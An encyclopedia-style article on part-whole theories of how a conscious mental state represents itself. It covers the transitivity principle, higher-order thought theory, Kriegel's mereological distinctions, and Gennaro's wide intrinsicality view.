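# Part-whole accounts of how a mental state represents itself

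## Why it is hard for a mental state to represent itself

Part-whole accounts of self-representation are theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes a mental state conscious. Nearly everyone now accepts that mental states, such as perceptions, thoughts, desires and emotions, are sometimes unconscious. According to one family of theories, a conscious state differs from an unconscious one by representing itself. For example, a conscious perception of a red tomato represents both the tomato and the perception itself. It is unclear how a brain state could represent itself. Part-whole theorists answer that a conscious state has parts, and that one part represents another, or represents the whole by representing that other part.

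A woman who consciously sees a ripe tomato is in a first-order state, which is a mental state about something other than a mental state. An unconscious state can also be about a tomato. In blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, patients seem to be blind in part of their visual field. Yet they guess with surprising accuracy what is there, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they can grasp objects in the blind region with about 80 per cent of normal accuracy or better. Such a patient might pick up the tomato while insisting that she saw nothing. Both women's visual systems represent the tomato, and a theory of consciousness has to explain what the patient lacks.

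### The transitivity principle

One natural answer is that the patient is unaware of seeing the tomato. Philosophers generalize this into the transitivity principle: a conscious state is a state its subject is aware of being in. David Rosenthal, its best-known defender, has long treated it as close to a truism. In *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (1986) wrote that conscious states "are simply mental states we are conscious of being in". In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026) still regards the principle as common sense that fixes what a theory of consciousness has to explain, and so as prior to his own theory.

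The principle can look circular because it explains being conscious by being conscious of something. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) replies that the word "conscious" has two uses. It takes an object when we say that a person is conscious *of* a tomato, but not when we say that a mental state is conscious. A person can be conscious of a thing by representing it, and representations seem able to function unconsciously, as suggested by subliminal priming experiments in which stimuli affect people's responses without being consciously perceived. So the principle explains the second use in terms of the first, and it explains the first in terms of representation.

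For a state to be conscious, the subject's awareness of it has to be of the right kind. Suppose a neurologist tells the blindsight patient that her visual system has just registered a tomato, and she believes him. She is now aware of being in that state, but she still does not consciously see the tomato. Weisberg and Rosenthal make the same point with a person who learns of his own jealousy from someone he trusts. They hold that the awareness must seem direct to the subject, not based on inference or testimony.

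From the principle it is a short way to representation. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, sets out the standard argument, which he draws from the philosopher William Lycan. Applied to the tomato, it runs:

1. If the woman were completely unaware of seeing the tomato, her seeing it would be unconscious.
2. So if her seeing is conscious, she is aware of it.
3. To be aware of something is to represent it.
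4. So if her seeing is conscious, she has a representation of it.

Philosophers call a representation of a mental state a higher-order representation. The argument implies that consciousness requires one, but having one is not sufficient, as the neurologist's patient shows.

The argument depends mainly on steps 1 and 3, and both have opponents. Fred Dretske denied step 1, holding that a perception makes a person conscious of the world and that she need not be conscious of the perception. His *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* contrasts watching one's son turn somersaults in the living room with watching the Olympics on television. The television viewer sees the athletes by seeing a screen, whereas the parent sees the boy directly, and the representations in the parent's head make the parent aware of him simply by occurring there. Likewise, the woman in the kitchen is aware of the tomato,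 but perception does not make her aware of her awareness.

Dretske argued against step 1 in 1993 with two patterns of spots, one of which contains a spot that the other lacks. In a version with tomatoes, someone studies two photographs of a market stall that match except for one extra tomato in the second. She consciously sees every tomato, including the extra one, but never notices a difference. Dretske took such cases to show that a person can have a conscious experience without being aware of having it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have replied that she can be aware of seeing the extra tomato without being aware that it is what distinguishes the photographs. The reply seems right about the photographs, but it does not refute Dretske's broader view of perception, and anyone who accepts that view has no need for conscious states to represent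 themselves.

Lycan himself, a prominent advocate of step 3, gave it up. In 2014 he and Sauret argued that attention makes people aware of their mental states by selecting those states, without representing them. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, the part-whole theorist Rocco Gennaro answers that awareness without representation is even more puzzling than the representational kind. Part-whole theories matter most to people who agree with Gennaro here and disagree with Dretske on step 1.

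### A separate thought

If the argument is sound, the woman has a representation of her seeing, but the argument doesn't show where that representation is. Lycan's original version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full, concludes that *another* of the subject's mental states represents the conscious one. His premises don't show that the two states are different.

Higher-order thought (HOT) theory, which Rosenthal introduced in 1986, keeps the word. His reasoning was that being conscious of something is, in general, a matter of having a thought about it. A mental state is therefore conscious when its subject has, at roughly the same time, a thought that she is in that state, and has it without relying on inference or on the senses. The woman sees the tomato, and she also thinks, in effect, "I am seeing something red." Rosenthal conjectured in that first paper that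 the seeing causes the thought. The thought is a distinct mental state, and either of the two could in principle occur alone. (Some theorists, among them David Armstrong and the earlier Lycan, preferred an inner perception to a thought, but they too kept the two states apart.)

If the thought "I am seeing something red" makes a woman's seeing of a tomato conscious, perhaps that thought has to be conscious as well. This seems to lead to a regress, because a third-order thought would have to make the second conscious, a fourth would have to do the same for the third, and the woman would need infinitely many thoughts to consciously see one tomato. Rosenthal answers that the second-order thought is usually unconscious. It makes the woman aware of her seeing without her being aware of the thought itself, so the series stops after two states. A third-order thought occurs only when she introspects,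 that is, when she turns her attention from the tomato to her seeing of it. The second-order thought then becomes conscious, while the third-order one normally stays unconscious.

This answer implies that people will not normally notice the thoughts, since most of them would be unconscious. Critics find this consequence hard to accept, but if it is right, the objection that nobody notices having the thoughts has no force. Rosenthal therefore presents them as theoretical posits, justified by what they explain.

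### A state that represents itself

Other philosophers think this gets the experience wrong, because the woman's awareness of seeing the tomato does not seem to them to be a second, hidden mental act. Kriegel describes the awareness as built into the experience, and he counts Franz Brentano, writing in 1874, and probably Aristotle among those who held a view of this kind. In its simplest form, the view is that the state that represents the seeing is identical to the seeing, so one state represents both the tomato and itself. This also blocks the regress without an unconscious awareness, because there is no further state for the woman to be aware or unaware of.

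Levine's *Subjective Consciousness*, a review of Kriegel's 2009 book of that title, reconstructs one of Kriegel's arguments for the view. If the woman's awareness of her seeing were unconscious, it would be hard to explain how anyone found out that conscious states always come with such awareness. Introspection is the obvious explanation, but Kriegel replies that introspecting itself makes one aware of one's states, so an introspector may be finding only the awareness she has just produced. Levine thinks this confuses two levels. On HOT theory, introspection adds a third-order state, through which the woman discovers the second-order state that was already there. Levine seems to be right, so the argument gives little reason to reject the view that the awareness is a separate thought.

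A second argument is that the woman's awareness of her seeing ought to be immediate. Kriegel suggests that it would be mediated if the seeing caused a separate thought, because that process takes time. A HOT theorist can answer that the awareness only has to seem immediate, and it can seem so if she doesn't notice the causal process. Perhaps the most serious objection to separate states is that the thought might misdescribe the seeing, or occur when there is no seeing at all. A state that literally represented itself would at least always represent something that exists.

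### The causal obstacle

So there are motives for literal self-representation, though the arguments are less than decisive. The main difficulty is to explain how it could happen. Many philosophers want a naturalistic account of representation, one that explains how a state of the brain can be about something in terms the natural sciences could use. The usual proposals rely on causation. Light from the tomato reaches the woman's eyes and sets off activity in her visual system, and that activity represents the tomato partly because tomatoes reliably cause activity of that sort. If all mental representation works in this way, a short argument rules out literal self-representation:

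1. A mental state represents something only if it stands in a suitable causal relation to that thing.
2. No mental state stands in a causal relation to itself.
3. So no mental state represents itself.

To represent itself the way it represents the tomato, the woman's seeing would have to help cause itself. Loosening the first premise to require only a lawlike correlation between a representation and its object does not obviously help, because every state correlates perfectly with itself. The blindsight patient's unconscious perception would then represent itself just as much as the ordinary woman's conscious perception does. Levine presumably has this in mind when he remarks that on causal accounts either everything represents itself or nothing does.

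Familiar examples of self-representation, such as the sentence "This sentence is in English", don't show that a mental state can represent itself. The sentence refers to itself without having to cause itself, but it refers to anything only because people use and understand it. Rosenthal holds, as many philosophers do, that words and pictures get their meaning from the mental states they express. A mental state has no interpreter inside the head, so it cannot get its meaning the way a sentence does.

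The first premise is the weaker of the two. Kriegel states the obstacle only "very roughly", and a philosopher could avoid it by treating representation as a basic, unexplained relation, though she would have to give up a naturalistic theory. She could also explain representation by a state's functional role, meaning what the state does in the rest of the mind. Levine grants that this might work for self-representation, but adds that Kriegel would then lose his case for higher-order representation, because simpler theories already explain a conscious state by its readiness to guide speech and action. Kriegel objects to those theories on the grounds that such readiness is merely a disposition, whereas the woman's awareness of seeing is actually present in her experience.

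HOT theory avoids the obstacle because it posits two states, one of which can cause the other. The separateness of these states, which Kriegel finds so unlike experience, makes the representation easy to understand.

### Dividing the state

Part-whole theorists try to keep that advantage while holding on to a single conscious state. Philosophers have arranged the parts in several ways, but in the arrangement that bears most directly on the causal obstacle the conscious state has two parts. Kriegel supplies labels for all three items:

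- **M** is the whole state, the woman's conscious sight of the tomato.
- **M◊** (M with a diamond) is the monitored part, which represents the tomato.
- **M\*** (M with a star) is the monitoring part, which represents M◊.

The tomato causes M◊, and M◊ causes M\*. Because M◊ and M\* are different parts of the state, nothing has to cause itself. Kriegel considers the objection that one part of a thing can no more cause another part than the thing can cause itself. He replies that a hard-boiled egg is hard because someone boiled it, though being hard and being boiled both belong to the same egg. A car is a simpler example, since its engine turns its wheels.

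This division creates two problems. First, M\* represents only M◊, which is part of M, so nothing in the account so far represents M itself, the state that was supposed to be conscious by representing itself. Second, the account looks much like HOT theory, which it was meant to replace. HOT theory already has one state that represents the tomato and another that represents the first state. Kriegel concedes that if the proposal merely adds the two together and calls the result the conscious state, its difference from HOT theory is superficial and perhaps only verbal. Rosenthal, who defends HOT theory, doubts that calling the awareness a part of the state it is about has any clear theoretical significance. A part-whole theorist therefore has to explain what joins M\* to M◊ and why the joining matters.

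Five proposals try to explain how a mental state can represent itself, and some can be combined. On Gennaro's wide intrinsicality view (WIV), the higher-order thought is part of the conscious state, whose boundaries philosophers had drawn too narrowly. Kriegel's cross-order integration adds that M\* and M◊ form a conscious state only if a cognitive process unifies them. In Robert Van Gulick's theory of higher-order global states (HOGS), the mind recruits the sight of the tomato into a larger integrated state, and awareness of the sight is implicit in that state. On the indirect representation proposal, M\* represents the whole of M by representing M◊, much as a painting can show a cabinet by showing its front door. On quotational theories, the higher-order thought contains the sight of the tomato, as a quotation contains the words quoted.

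## The ways a state and the awareness of it can be joined

Dividing a conscious state into two parts is only one way to tie the state to the subject's awareness of it. Kriegel sets out eleven versions of the general idea, though several just combine or refine others. All eleven conflict with HOT theorists' view that a woman's sight of a tomato and her awareness of that sight are logically independent, so that either could occur without the other. In Kriegel's versions, a conscious state and the awareness of it stand in a constitutive relation, one that does not hold merely by accident. Identity is the strongest such relation. Parthood is another, and some philosophers conceive of it as partial identity.

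### Four arrangements

In everyday speech, a part is less than the whole. In mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, philosophers call such a part a proper part and use "part" more broadly. In *Brentano's Mereology*, Kriegel defines a part of a thing as either a proper part of it or the thing itself, so everything is a part of itself.

Either the whole state or a proper part of it may do the representing, and either may be represented, which gives four arrangements.

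| Arrangement | In symbols | In the tomato case | Kriegel's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (version 1) | M\* is M, so M represents itself | One state represents the tomato and itself | A state cannot cause itself |
| Part represents whole (version 2) | M\* is a proper part of M and represents M | The woman's awareness is part of her conscious sight and represents all of it | A state cannot cause its own part |
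| Part represents part (version 4) | M\* and M◊ are proper parts of M, and M\* represents M◊ | One part of her conscious sight represents the tomato, and her awareness represents that part | The difference from HOT theory may be verbal |
| Containment (version 6) | M is a proper part of M\*, which represents M | Her awareness contains her sight of the tomato | Ordinary experience gives no reason to believe it |

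Kriegel attributes containment to Bernard Kobes but discusses it only briefly, because it seems to him that the awareness belongs to the experience rather than the other way round.

He also formulates three disjunctive versions, which let conscious states differ in structure. One allows identity or part-represents-whole, another allows part-represents-whole or part-represents-part, and the most permissive allows all four arrangements. A disjunctive claim is safer because it is true if any of its options is. But Kriegel finds these versions too permissive, because "consciousness" seems to him to be a natural kind term like "gold". All gold has the same atomic number, and he expects conscious states to share some comparable structure. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it doesn't refute the disjunctive versions, since a term that seems to name a single kind may cover several, as chemists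 found when they discovered that "jade" covered two minerals.

Some neighbouring theories do not fit comfortably into even the most permissive version of a scheme built on identity and parthood. Peter Carruthers holds that a state's disposition to cause a higher-order state helps determine what the first state represents. Robert Lurz holds that M\* represents what the conscious state represents, not the state itself.

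Part-represents-whole and part-represents-part are more alike than they seem. Classical mereology, the standard formal system, includes an axiom of supplementation, under which anything with a proper part has another proper part that does not overlap the first. So if the woman's awareness is a proper part of her conscious sight, the sight must have another proper part, and the obvious candidate is M◊, which represents the tomato. Both arrangements then give the conscious state the same two parts. They differ over whether M\* represents the whole state or only M◊, and a theorist could try to combine them by saying that M\* represents the whole by representing M◊.

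### Logical parts

Kriegel says that awareness is a *logical* part of a conscious state. It is not a spatial part, like part of a tomato, or a temporal part, like the first minute of an hour. For example, someone who is glad that the weather is nice necessarily also believes that it is nice. Her belief is built into her gladness rather than being an extra mental act that accompanies it, so Kriegel concludes that the belief is a logical part of the gladness. He suggests that a person's awareness of a conscious experience is likewise built into the experience.

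There is no general bar to speaking of mental states in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of mereology, the theory places no restriction on what can have parts, and its examples include events, numbers and properties. But the gladness example does not settle what logical parthood is. "Built into" has to mean more than "necessary for", because nobody can be glad about the weather without existing, yet a person's existence is not a part of her gladness. Kriegel concedes that logical parthood is hard to analyse and leaves the task to later work.

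He also doesn't say what the rest of the gladness consists of. A farmer hoping for rain may believe that the weather is nice without being glad about it. By supplementation, the glad person's state should have some further part that the farmer lacks, perhaps a desire for sunshine or a feeling of pleasure. But there may be no further part, since Brentano, an early believer in self-representing states, rejected supplementation for some wholes. Kriegel reports that, for Brentano, wise Socrates has Socrates as its only proper part, because wisdom enriches Socrates without being a second thing added to him. Gladness could be a belief enriched in the same way. But if the analogy with consciousness then held, a conscious sight would be an enriched awareness, with no separate M◊ for the awareness to represent.

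Another difficulty concerns which items can exist alone. Kriegel illustrates Brentano's distinctions with a person who notices a loud airplane overhead. Her seeing it and her hearing it could each occur without the other. She could also perceive it without noticing it, but she could not notice it without perceiving it. On Brentano's view, her perceiving the airplane and her awareness of perceiving it could not occur without each other. Belief and gladness are related as perceiving and noticing are, because the farmer has the belief without the gladness and nobody has the gladness without the belief. If awareness is part of a conscious sight in the way that the belief is part of the gladness, then the awareness could occur without the conscious sight, which Brentano would have denied. The example therefore gives Kriegel a looser connection than Brentano described, and looser than talk of built-in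 awareness suggests.

The largest gap concerns representation, because the belief that the weather is nice is about the weather, not about the gladness or any other part of the gladness. At most, then, the example shows that one mental state can include another. It doesn't help explain how an included state could be an awareness of the state that includes it, or of that state's other parts.

### The causal obstacle again

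Naturalistic theories usually require a thing to help cause the states that represent it. This makes literal self-representation hard to understand, and the difficulty remains if only a part of the state represents the whole. If M\* represents the whole of M, then M must help cause M\*. But M\* is part of M, so M does not exist until M\* does and cannot help cause it. Kriegel likewise says that gladness cannot cause the belief it includes.

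One might object that M and M\* are at least two things, and if they were identical there would be only one. According to *Causation and Distinct Events*, almost everyone who works on causation agrees that a cause and its effect must be distinct, and they have usually assumed that "distinct" means "not identical". If that were all it meant, a state could cause one of its own parts.

For a counterfactual theory of causation, "distinct" has to mean more than "not identical". On such a theory, one event causes another, roughly, if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* points out that you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr". Yet writing the two letters did not cause you to write the name, since it was part of writing the name. The entry therefore counts two events as distinct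 only if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this type, also required that they have no part in common.

Lewis did allow that an event can cause itself indirectly, by causing a wholly distinct event that then causes the first. To cause itself this way, the woman's sight of the tomato would have to cause some other event that then caused the sight. Such a loop might be possible with time travel, but ordinary seeing does not work that way.

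Part-represents-part is more promising, because M comes into existence only once M◊ has caused M\*, so the state as a whole never has to cause anything inside itself. Kriegel also uses this order to explain why the woman's awareness is immediate. He argues that because M does not exist before M\*, no process leads from M to the awareness of it. That is true, but a process still leads from M◊ to M\*, and nothing in the proposal makes it shorter than the process HOT theorists posit.

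### Testing the hard-boiled egg

Causation between M◊ and M\* would still be impossible if logical parts of a single thing could never cause one another. Kriegel credits this objection to Amie Thomasson and the reply about the hard-boiled egg to Keith Lehrer.

The reply treats the egg's hardness and boiledness as logical parts of the egg, and so assumes that a thing's properties are parts of it. L. A. Paul defends a contentious view of this kind in *Logical Parts* (2002), on which ordinary objects are bundles of properties. A blog post, *L.A. Paul's logical parts*, notes a conflict with the principle that any collection of things has a sum. If squareness and roundness have a sum, that sum has both properties as parts, so on Paul's view it is both square and round, which is impossible. Paul could restrict the principle, but then the egg reply would depend on the restriction she chose.

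Even if properties are parts, the egg differs from the gladness. The same egg was once raw, so being hard and being boiled are not essential to it in the way that belief is essential to being glad. Kriegel seems to have two notions of logical part, one for each example.

The egg also does not clearly show one part of a thing causally affecting another part that is present with it. To call the egg boiled is to say something about its past. Boiling hardened the egg by heating its proteins, but the boiling ended before anyone served the egg and is not a part of the egg on the plate. In a conscious state, by contrast, M◊ has to be present along with M\*.

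A row of dominoes is a better example. One domino's fall causes the next, and both falls are parts of a single collapse. The falls are also distinct by the encyclopedia's standard, because they are two events, neither is part of the other, and either domino could have fallen without the other. If M◊ and M\* are non-overlapping events in the brain, one can cause the other in the same way.

So Kriegel can answer the objection without using the notion of a logical part. M◊ can cause M\* because the two don't overlap, just as the falls of two dominoes don't overlap. It would be simpler to drop the examples of the egg and the gladness and say that M◊ and M\* are events that together make up a larger event.

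### Mere sums and complexes

This leaves the question of what makes M◊ and M\* one state. In classical mereology, any things at all, even the tomato and the Eiffel Tower, have a sum, which has each of them as a part and whose every part overlaps at least one of them. A HOT theorist who accepts classical mereology therefore already believes that the woman's sight and her separate thought about it have a sum. If M is only that sum, the part-whole theorist has just named something this HOT theorist already accepts.

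Kriegel's solution is to distinguish two kinds of whole by how they can cease to exist. Let W be a whole with components C₁ to Cₙ:

- W is a **mere sum** if and only if W's ceasing to exist entails that at least one of its components has ceased to exist.
- W is a **complex** if and only if W's ceasing to exist does not entail this. W can perish though every component survives.

A molecule is a complex. If a chemist separates a water molecule into two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, the molecule no longer exists. The atoms remain, and so does their mere sum, even though the atoms are now scattered. Kriegel's other example is Hawaii as a political unit, which consists of islands under one government. If that government dissolved for good, the state of Hawaii would no longer exist, but the islands would remain.

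Suppose that, for a moment, the woman in the kitchen still has M◊ representing the tomato and M\* representing M◊, but whatever had joined them stops doing so. She is still in the conscious state if M is a mere sum, but that state has ended if M is a complex. HOT theorists would say that her sight is still conscious, other things being equal, because she still has a suitable representation of it. A theorist who treats M as a complex therefore disagrees with HOT theory about a possible case, not just about what to call the conscious state. Kriegel counts his own theory and Van Gulick's as complex views. He reads Gennaro's as a sum view, but Gennaro disputes this.

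Complexes are hard to reconcile with classical mereology's axiom of extensionality, by which things with exactly the same parts are identical. Before the chemist intervened, the molecule and the mere sum of its atoms seemed to have the same parts. Yet the sum survived and the molecule did not, so they cannot have been identical. Anyone who believes in complexes must therefore reject the axiom or find a part of the molecule that the sum lacks. Brentano took the opposite view, that three atoms together are not a fourth thing. The problem is not specific to theories of consciousness, since it arises for anyone who thinks that a molecule can perish while its atoms survive.

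The parts of a complex must be able to outlast it. M\* must therefore be able to exist after M has gone, as an oxygen atom can outlast a molecule. Brentano denied this when he held that perceiving and the awareness of perceiving are inseparable. By treating the conscious state as a complex, Kriegel has a real disagreement with HOT theory about the whole, but he must agree with HOT theorists that the awareness could exist outside it.

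### What can hold a complex together

Whether a particular theory describes a complex depends on the relation that it posits between the parts. Kriegel sets three conditions on a complex-making relation, R:

1. The whole depends on R for its existence and its identity.
2. None of the parts depends on R for its existence or its identity.
3. R is not merely spatial or temporal.

Chemical bonding satisfies all three conditions in the molecule, and shared government does so in Hawaii. For conscious states, Kriegel proposes a cognitive process that integrates M◊ and M\*.

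Kriegel needs the second condition to answer the objection that M could never be a mere sum, because in every version that divides the conscious state, M\* represents M◊, and so a relation already connects the two parts. He replies that representing M◊ is essential to M\*, so M\* would cease to exist if it stopped representing M◊. M would then cease to exist only because one of its parts had, which is how a mere sum ceases to exist.

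This reply fits badly with the causal account of representation. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun causes it, but arguably the same burn could have come from a lamp without being a sunburn. If M\* is like the burn, it could have existed without representing M◊, and representation satisfies the second condition after all. If M\* could not have existed without M◊, then M\* implies M◊, and by the standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the two are not distinct enough for M◊ to cause M\*. Unless Kriegel rejects that part of the standard, he can't easily claim both that M◊ causes M\* and that representation is too essential to M\* to make a complex.

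The third condition answers a similar objection, that M is already a complex because any plausible theory will require M◊ and M\* to occur at about the same time in the same head. Kriegel suggests that relations of time and place are not substantive enough to make a complex. Mark Johnston, in *Hylomorphism*, asks what could justify such a distinction. Bonding seems to produce a new item, but being six feet from something does not. Johnston observes that scientists who study matter take this difference for granted and investigate the forces that hold things together. He raises the possibility that the difference is a projection of our own way of experiencing and thinking about things.

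Kriegel's persistence test also casts doubt on the third condition. If someone drags the stones of a stone circle into a straight line, every stone survives but the circle is gone. The circle was therefore a complex by this test, although the relation among its stones was spatial. Kriegel would have to say either that the circle still exists or that his test and his conditions pick out different wholes.

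Kriegel could have met the objection without the third condition, but the whole would then be a mere sum by the persistence test. While M◊ and M\* both persist, they exist at the same time, and neither can move to another person's head, so a whole that required only this would never perish while both of its parts survived. Kriegel needs a relation that could lapse while the woman's visual system still represented the tomato and she still represented her seeing. He also expects this relation to affect what the whole can do, since a unified state should have causal powers that a mere sum of the same parts would lack.

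## Gennaro's wide intrinsicality view

Gennaro's is the part-whole account closest to HOT theory. He keeps Rosenthal's two items, a first-order state and a thought about it, and his only change is to count the thought as part of the conscious state.

In his 1996 book *Consciousness and Self-Consciousness*, Gennaro called the higher-order thought a metapsychological thought, or MET, and described a conscious state in two ways. In the first, the state has the property "accompanied by a MET". In the second, which he named the wide intrinsicality view (WIV), the MET is part of the conscious state. In a passage that Kriegel quotes, Gennaro wrote that "we might individuate conscious states 'widely'" in this way. Consciousness is then an intrinsic property of the state, one it has in itself, as a tomato has its shape.

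To individuate something is to say where it ends and the next thing begins. One geographer may count only the moving water as the river, while another includes the bed and banks, though both are mapping the same valley. Similarly, if we individuate narrowly, the woman in the kitchen has a conscious perception of the tomato and a separate thought about that perception. If we individuate widely, the same two items in her head are parts of one conscious state, with the perception as M◊ and the thought as M\*.

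### From Sartre to the brain

Gennaro has held the wide intrinsicality view (WIV) ever since, but he has supported it in different ways. In *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance* (2015), he restates an argument he first made in 2002, that Jean-Paul Sartre's theory of consciousness had much the same structure. Sartre held that someone who sees a chair is also conscious of seeing it, without reflecting, and that this is not a second act of consciousness. He wrote of consciousness "(of)" self, with the "of" in parentheses because he thought only grammar required it. Gennaro takes Sartre to mean that the awareness is part of the conscious state, as it is in the WIV. Sartre is a precedent for little else in the theory. Gennaro grants that Sartre apparently rejected unconscious mental states, whereas the awareness in the WIV is unconscious, and that Sartre may not have regarded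 the awareness as a representation.

A 2006 chapter placed the WIV between the view that a state literally represents itself and Rosenthal's "extrinsic" theory. In *Representationalism, peripheral awareness, and the transparency of experience*, Gennaro (2007) based the WIV partly on Kant's argument that experience requires both sensory input and concepts. He proposed that conscious states are global brain states that combine perceptual input with higher-order conceptual activity directed at that input. He admitted that the idea of one part of a mental state representing another was "perhaps somewhat mysterious".

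Gennaro gives his fullest statement of the view in *The Consciousness Paradox* (2012). In *Reply to Gennaro*, Fred Adams and Charlotte Shreve quote his claim from the book that what makes a state conscious is intrinsic to it, although the state also has an "inner self-referential and relational element". In a later answer to the same critics, *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory*, Gennaro still thinks it best to treat the higher-order thought as part of a complex state that also includes the mental state it is about.

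### Perceiving and introspecting

When the woman simply looks at the tomato, her thought that she is seeing something red is unconscious. On the WIV, this thought and her perception form a single state.

Now suppose she wonders whether the red looks duller than it did yesterday, and turns her attention to her seeing. Her thought about the seeing is now conscious, and an unconscious third-order thought accompanies it. Gennaro holds that the conscious thought is entirely distinct from the state it is about. She is therefore in two states: the seeing, and an introspective state made up of the conscious thought and the unconscious one about it.

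It is unclear why the boundary should move in introspection. Gennaro says that introspection involves a greater "gap" between thought and object, and he connects the gap with error, since people can be wrong about the states they introspect. But in both cases a second-order thought represents a seeing, and adding a third-order thought does not obviously detach the second-order thought from the seeing.

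The seeing itself is also a puzzle, because it presumably stays conscious while she examines it. According to the WIV, it can do so only if it is paired with an unconscious thought about it. If that thought has become conscious and now belongs to a different state, her seeing should become unconscious just as she attends to it. Gennaro could reply that the original thought remains unconscious and part of the same state as the seeing, and that the introspective thought is a new one. The woman would then have both thoughts about her seeing at once. This is consistent, but it gives up the usual HOT account, on which introspection makes the original thought conscious.

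### Can a conscious state have an unconscious part?

Kriegel thinks it "doubly implausible" that M\* is an unconscious part of a conscious state. Mental states can be conscious or unconscious, but he finds it unclear in what sense their parts could be either. If a part could be conscious, he supposes, that would be because it belonged to a conscious state. Every part of a conscious state would then be conscious, so an unconscious part would be a contradiction.

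Gennaro has two reasons for making the thought unconscious. One is the regress that would follow if every such thought had to be conscious. The other comes from examining his own experience. In the 2007 paper he distinguishes what a person focuses on from what she is only peripherally aware of, and he accepts three combinations:

- A man concentrating on his computer screen is dimly aware of the calendar on the wall.
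- Someone working out what she believes about the death penalty focuses on her feelings for the victim's family, and is dimly aware of her wish that no innocent person be executed.
- A student lost in a daydream still dimly hears the lecture.

Kriegel's theory needs the fourth combination, in which a person attends to the world while being dimly conscious of her own perceiving. Gennaro rejects this combination. He says he finds no such awareness in his own experience, which seems to him completely outer-directed unless he is introspecting. He suspects that people who report it have shifted quickly between perceiving and introspecting without noticing. Kriegel does find the awareness in his own experience, and further introspection seems unlikely to settle the disagreement.

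These reasons bear on whether M\* is unconscious, but they don't settle whether an unconscious thought can be part of a conscious state. A better answer to Kriegel starts from the transitivity principle. For a HOT theorist, a thing is conscious because its subject has a suitable thought about it, not because it belongs to a conscious state. The woman has a thought about M◊ but none about M\*, so M◊ is conscious and M\* is not. This gives a clear sense in which parts of states can be conscious or unconscious. A part also need not share the properties of its whole, since a brightly lit room can contain a dark cupboard.

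But the woman has no thought about M, the whole state, either. By the same standard M is unconscious, and the only conscious item is M◊, as Rosenthal says. Gennaro comes close to conceding this in *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs* (Gennaro 2015), a reply to David Pereplyotchik, where he repeats a remark from his book that on HOT theory "the lower-order state is supposed to be the conscious one". He could say that M is conscious in a derivative sense, because it contains both M◊ and the thought that makes M◊ conscious, but this looks like a decision about how to use the word. Or he could say that M\* represents the whole by representing M◊, but that is a substantial further claim that does not follow from wide individuation.

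### The advantages Gennaro claims

The view's main supposed advantage is that it treats consciousness as intrinsic. Gennaro finds it odd to say that something entirely outside a mental state makes it conscious. If scientists discover the neural correlates of consciousness, meaning the brain activity that accompanies it, he expects them to treat that activity as part of conscious brain states.

This may achieve little, as the river example shows. Having banks is intrinsic to the river if we count the banks as part of it, but the water is related to the banks exactly as before. Likewise, containing a thought about M◊ is intrinsic to M, but M◊ is still conscious because of something outside M◊. If it seems to the woman that her *seeing* is conscious in itself, the WIV supports this impression only if what she calls her seeing already includes the thought, which according to Gennaro she does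 not notice. The argument from the brain is also inconclusive, because Rosenthal can agree that conscious seeing requires activity in two places and say that one activity is the seeing and the other is the thought.

Gennaro also argues from the influence of concepts on experience. *H.O.T. Theory, Concepts, and Synesthesia* (Gennaro 2016) discusses the familiar drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. The lines stay the same, but the experience changes with the concept the viewer applies. Similarly, wine may taste different to someone who has learned new concepts on a wine-tasting course. Gennaro locates the relevant concepts in the higher-order thought. The wine example may show that higher-order thoughts matter to experience, but it can't show that this influence makes them part of the experience. Gennaro credits the example to Rosenthal, who uses it to support a theory on which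 the thought is separate.

Gennaro also claims that the WIV handles mismatch better, since on his view no conscious state results when the concepts in the two parts are incompatible. He ends his reply to Pereplyotchik by concluding that the WIV is superior to Rosenthal's theory "or at least just as plausible".

### The problem of the rock

Thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so higher-order thought (HOT) theory needs to explain why thinking about a perception would make the perception conscious. Leopold Stubenberg named this the problem of the rock. Gennaro's *The HOT theory of consciousness* (2005) discusses both this problem, which suggests that the theory proves too much, and the "hard problem" of why experience exists at all, which suggests that it proves too little.

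Gennaro answers that there must be "something special about the object" of the thought as well as about the thought. A perception, unlike a rock, is mental. A review of his 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this leaves the original question open, because it doesn't explain how being thought about makes even a mental state conscious. The objection is fair, and the blindsight patient who believes the neurologist shows that being mental isn't sufficient anyway.

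The wide intrinsicality view allows Gennaro to say more than that rocks are not mental. A perception and a thought can be parts of one brain state, and a rock can't be part of any brain state. But in classical mereology the rock and the geologist's thought have a sum, just as the woman's perception and her thought do. If the perception and the thought are united only by having a sum, Gennaro can again say only that rocks are not mental. His answer needs a relation that holds between a perception and a thought but not between a thought and a rock.

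Gennaro's account of concepts suggests how a higher-order thought could affect a perception, whereas a geologist's thought about a rock does nothing to the rock. In his example, a person consciously sees a brown tree as a brown tree partly because her higher-order thought applies the concepts BROWN and TREE to incoming visual information. The reviewer asks why the concepts have to be in a higher-order thought, since a first-order state could also apply the concept TREE. Gennaro also says it is "not a legitimate question" why applying concepts in higher-order thoughts should produce consciousness at all. He holds that the chain of explanation ends there, but that is the step the rock example was meant to test.

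Rosenthal avoids the problem by denying that the thought confers anything on its object. In the reviewer's version of his view, a person is in a conscious state when she is suitably aware of *herself* as being in that state, and nobody can be aware of herself as being in a rock. The reviewer prefers this answer, but Gennaro can't adopt it, because on that view the first-order state need not exist.

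### A sum or a complex?

Gennaro therefore needs a real connection between the parts, and Kriegel objects that he doesn't have one. According to Kriegel, what makes M\* and M◊ one state on the WIV is "simply our decision to treat them as such". The whole would then be a mere sum of its parts. The 1996 wording is open to this reading, because saying that "we might individuate" states widely suggests that we could just as well individuate them narrowly.

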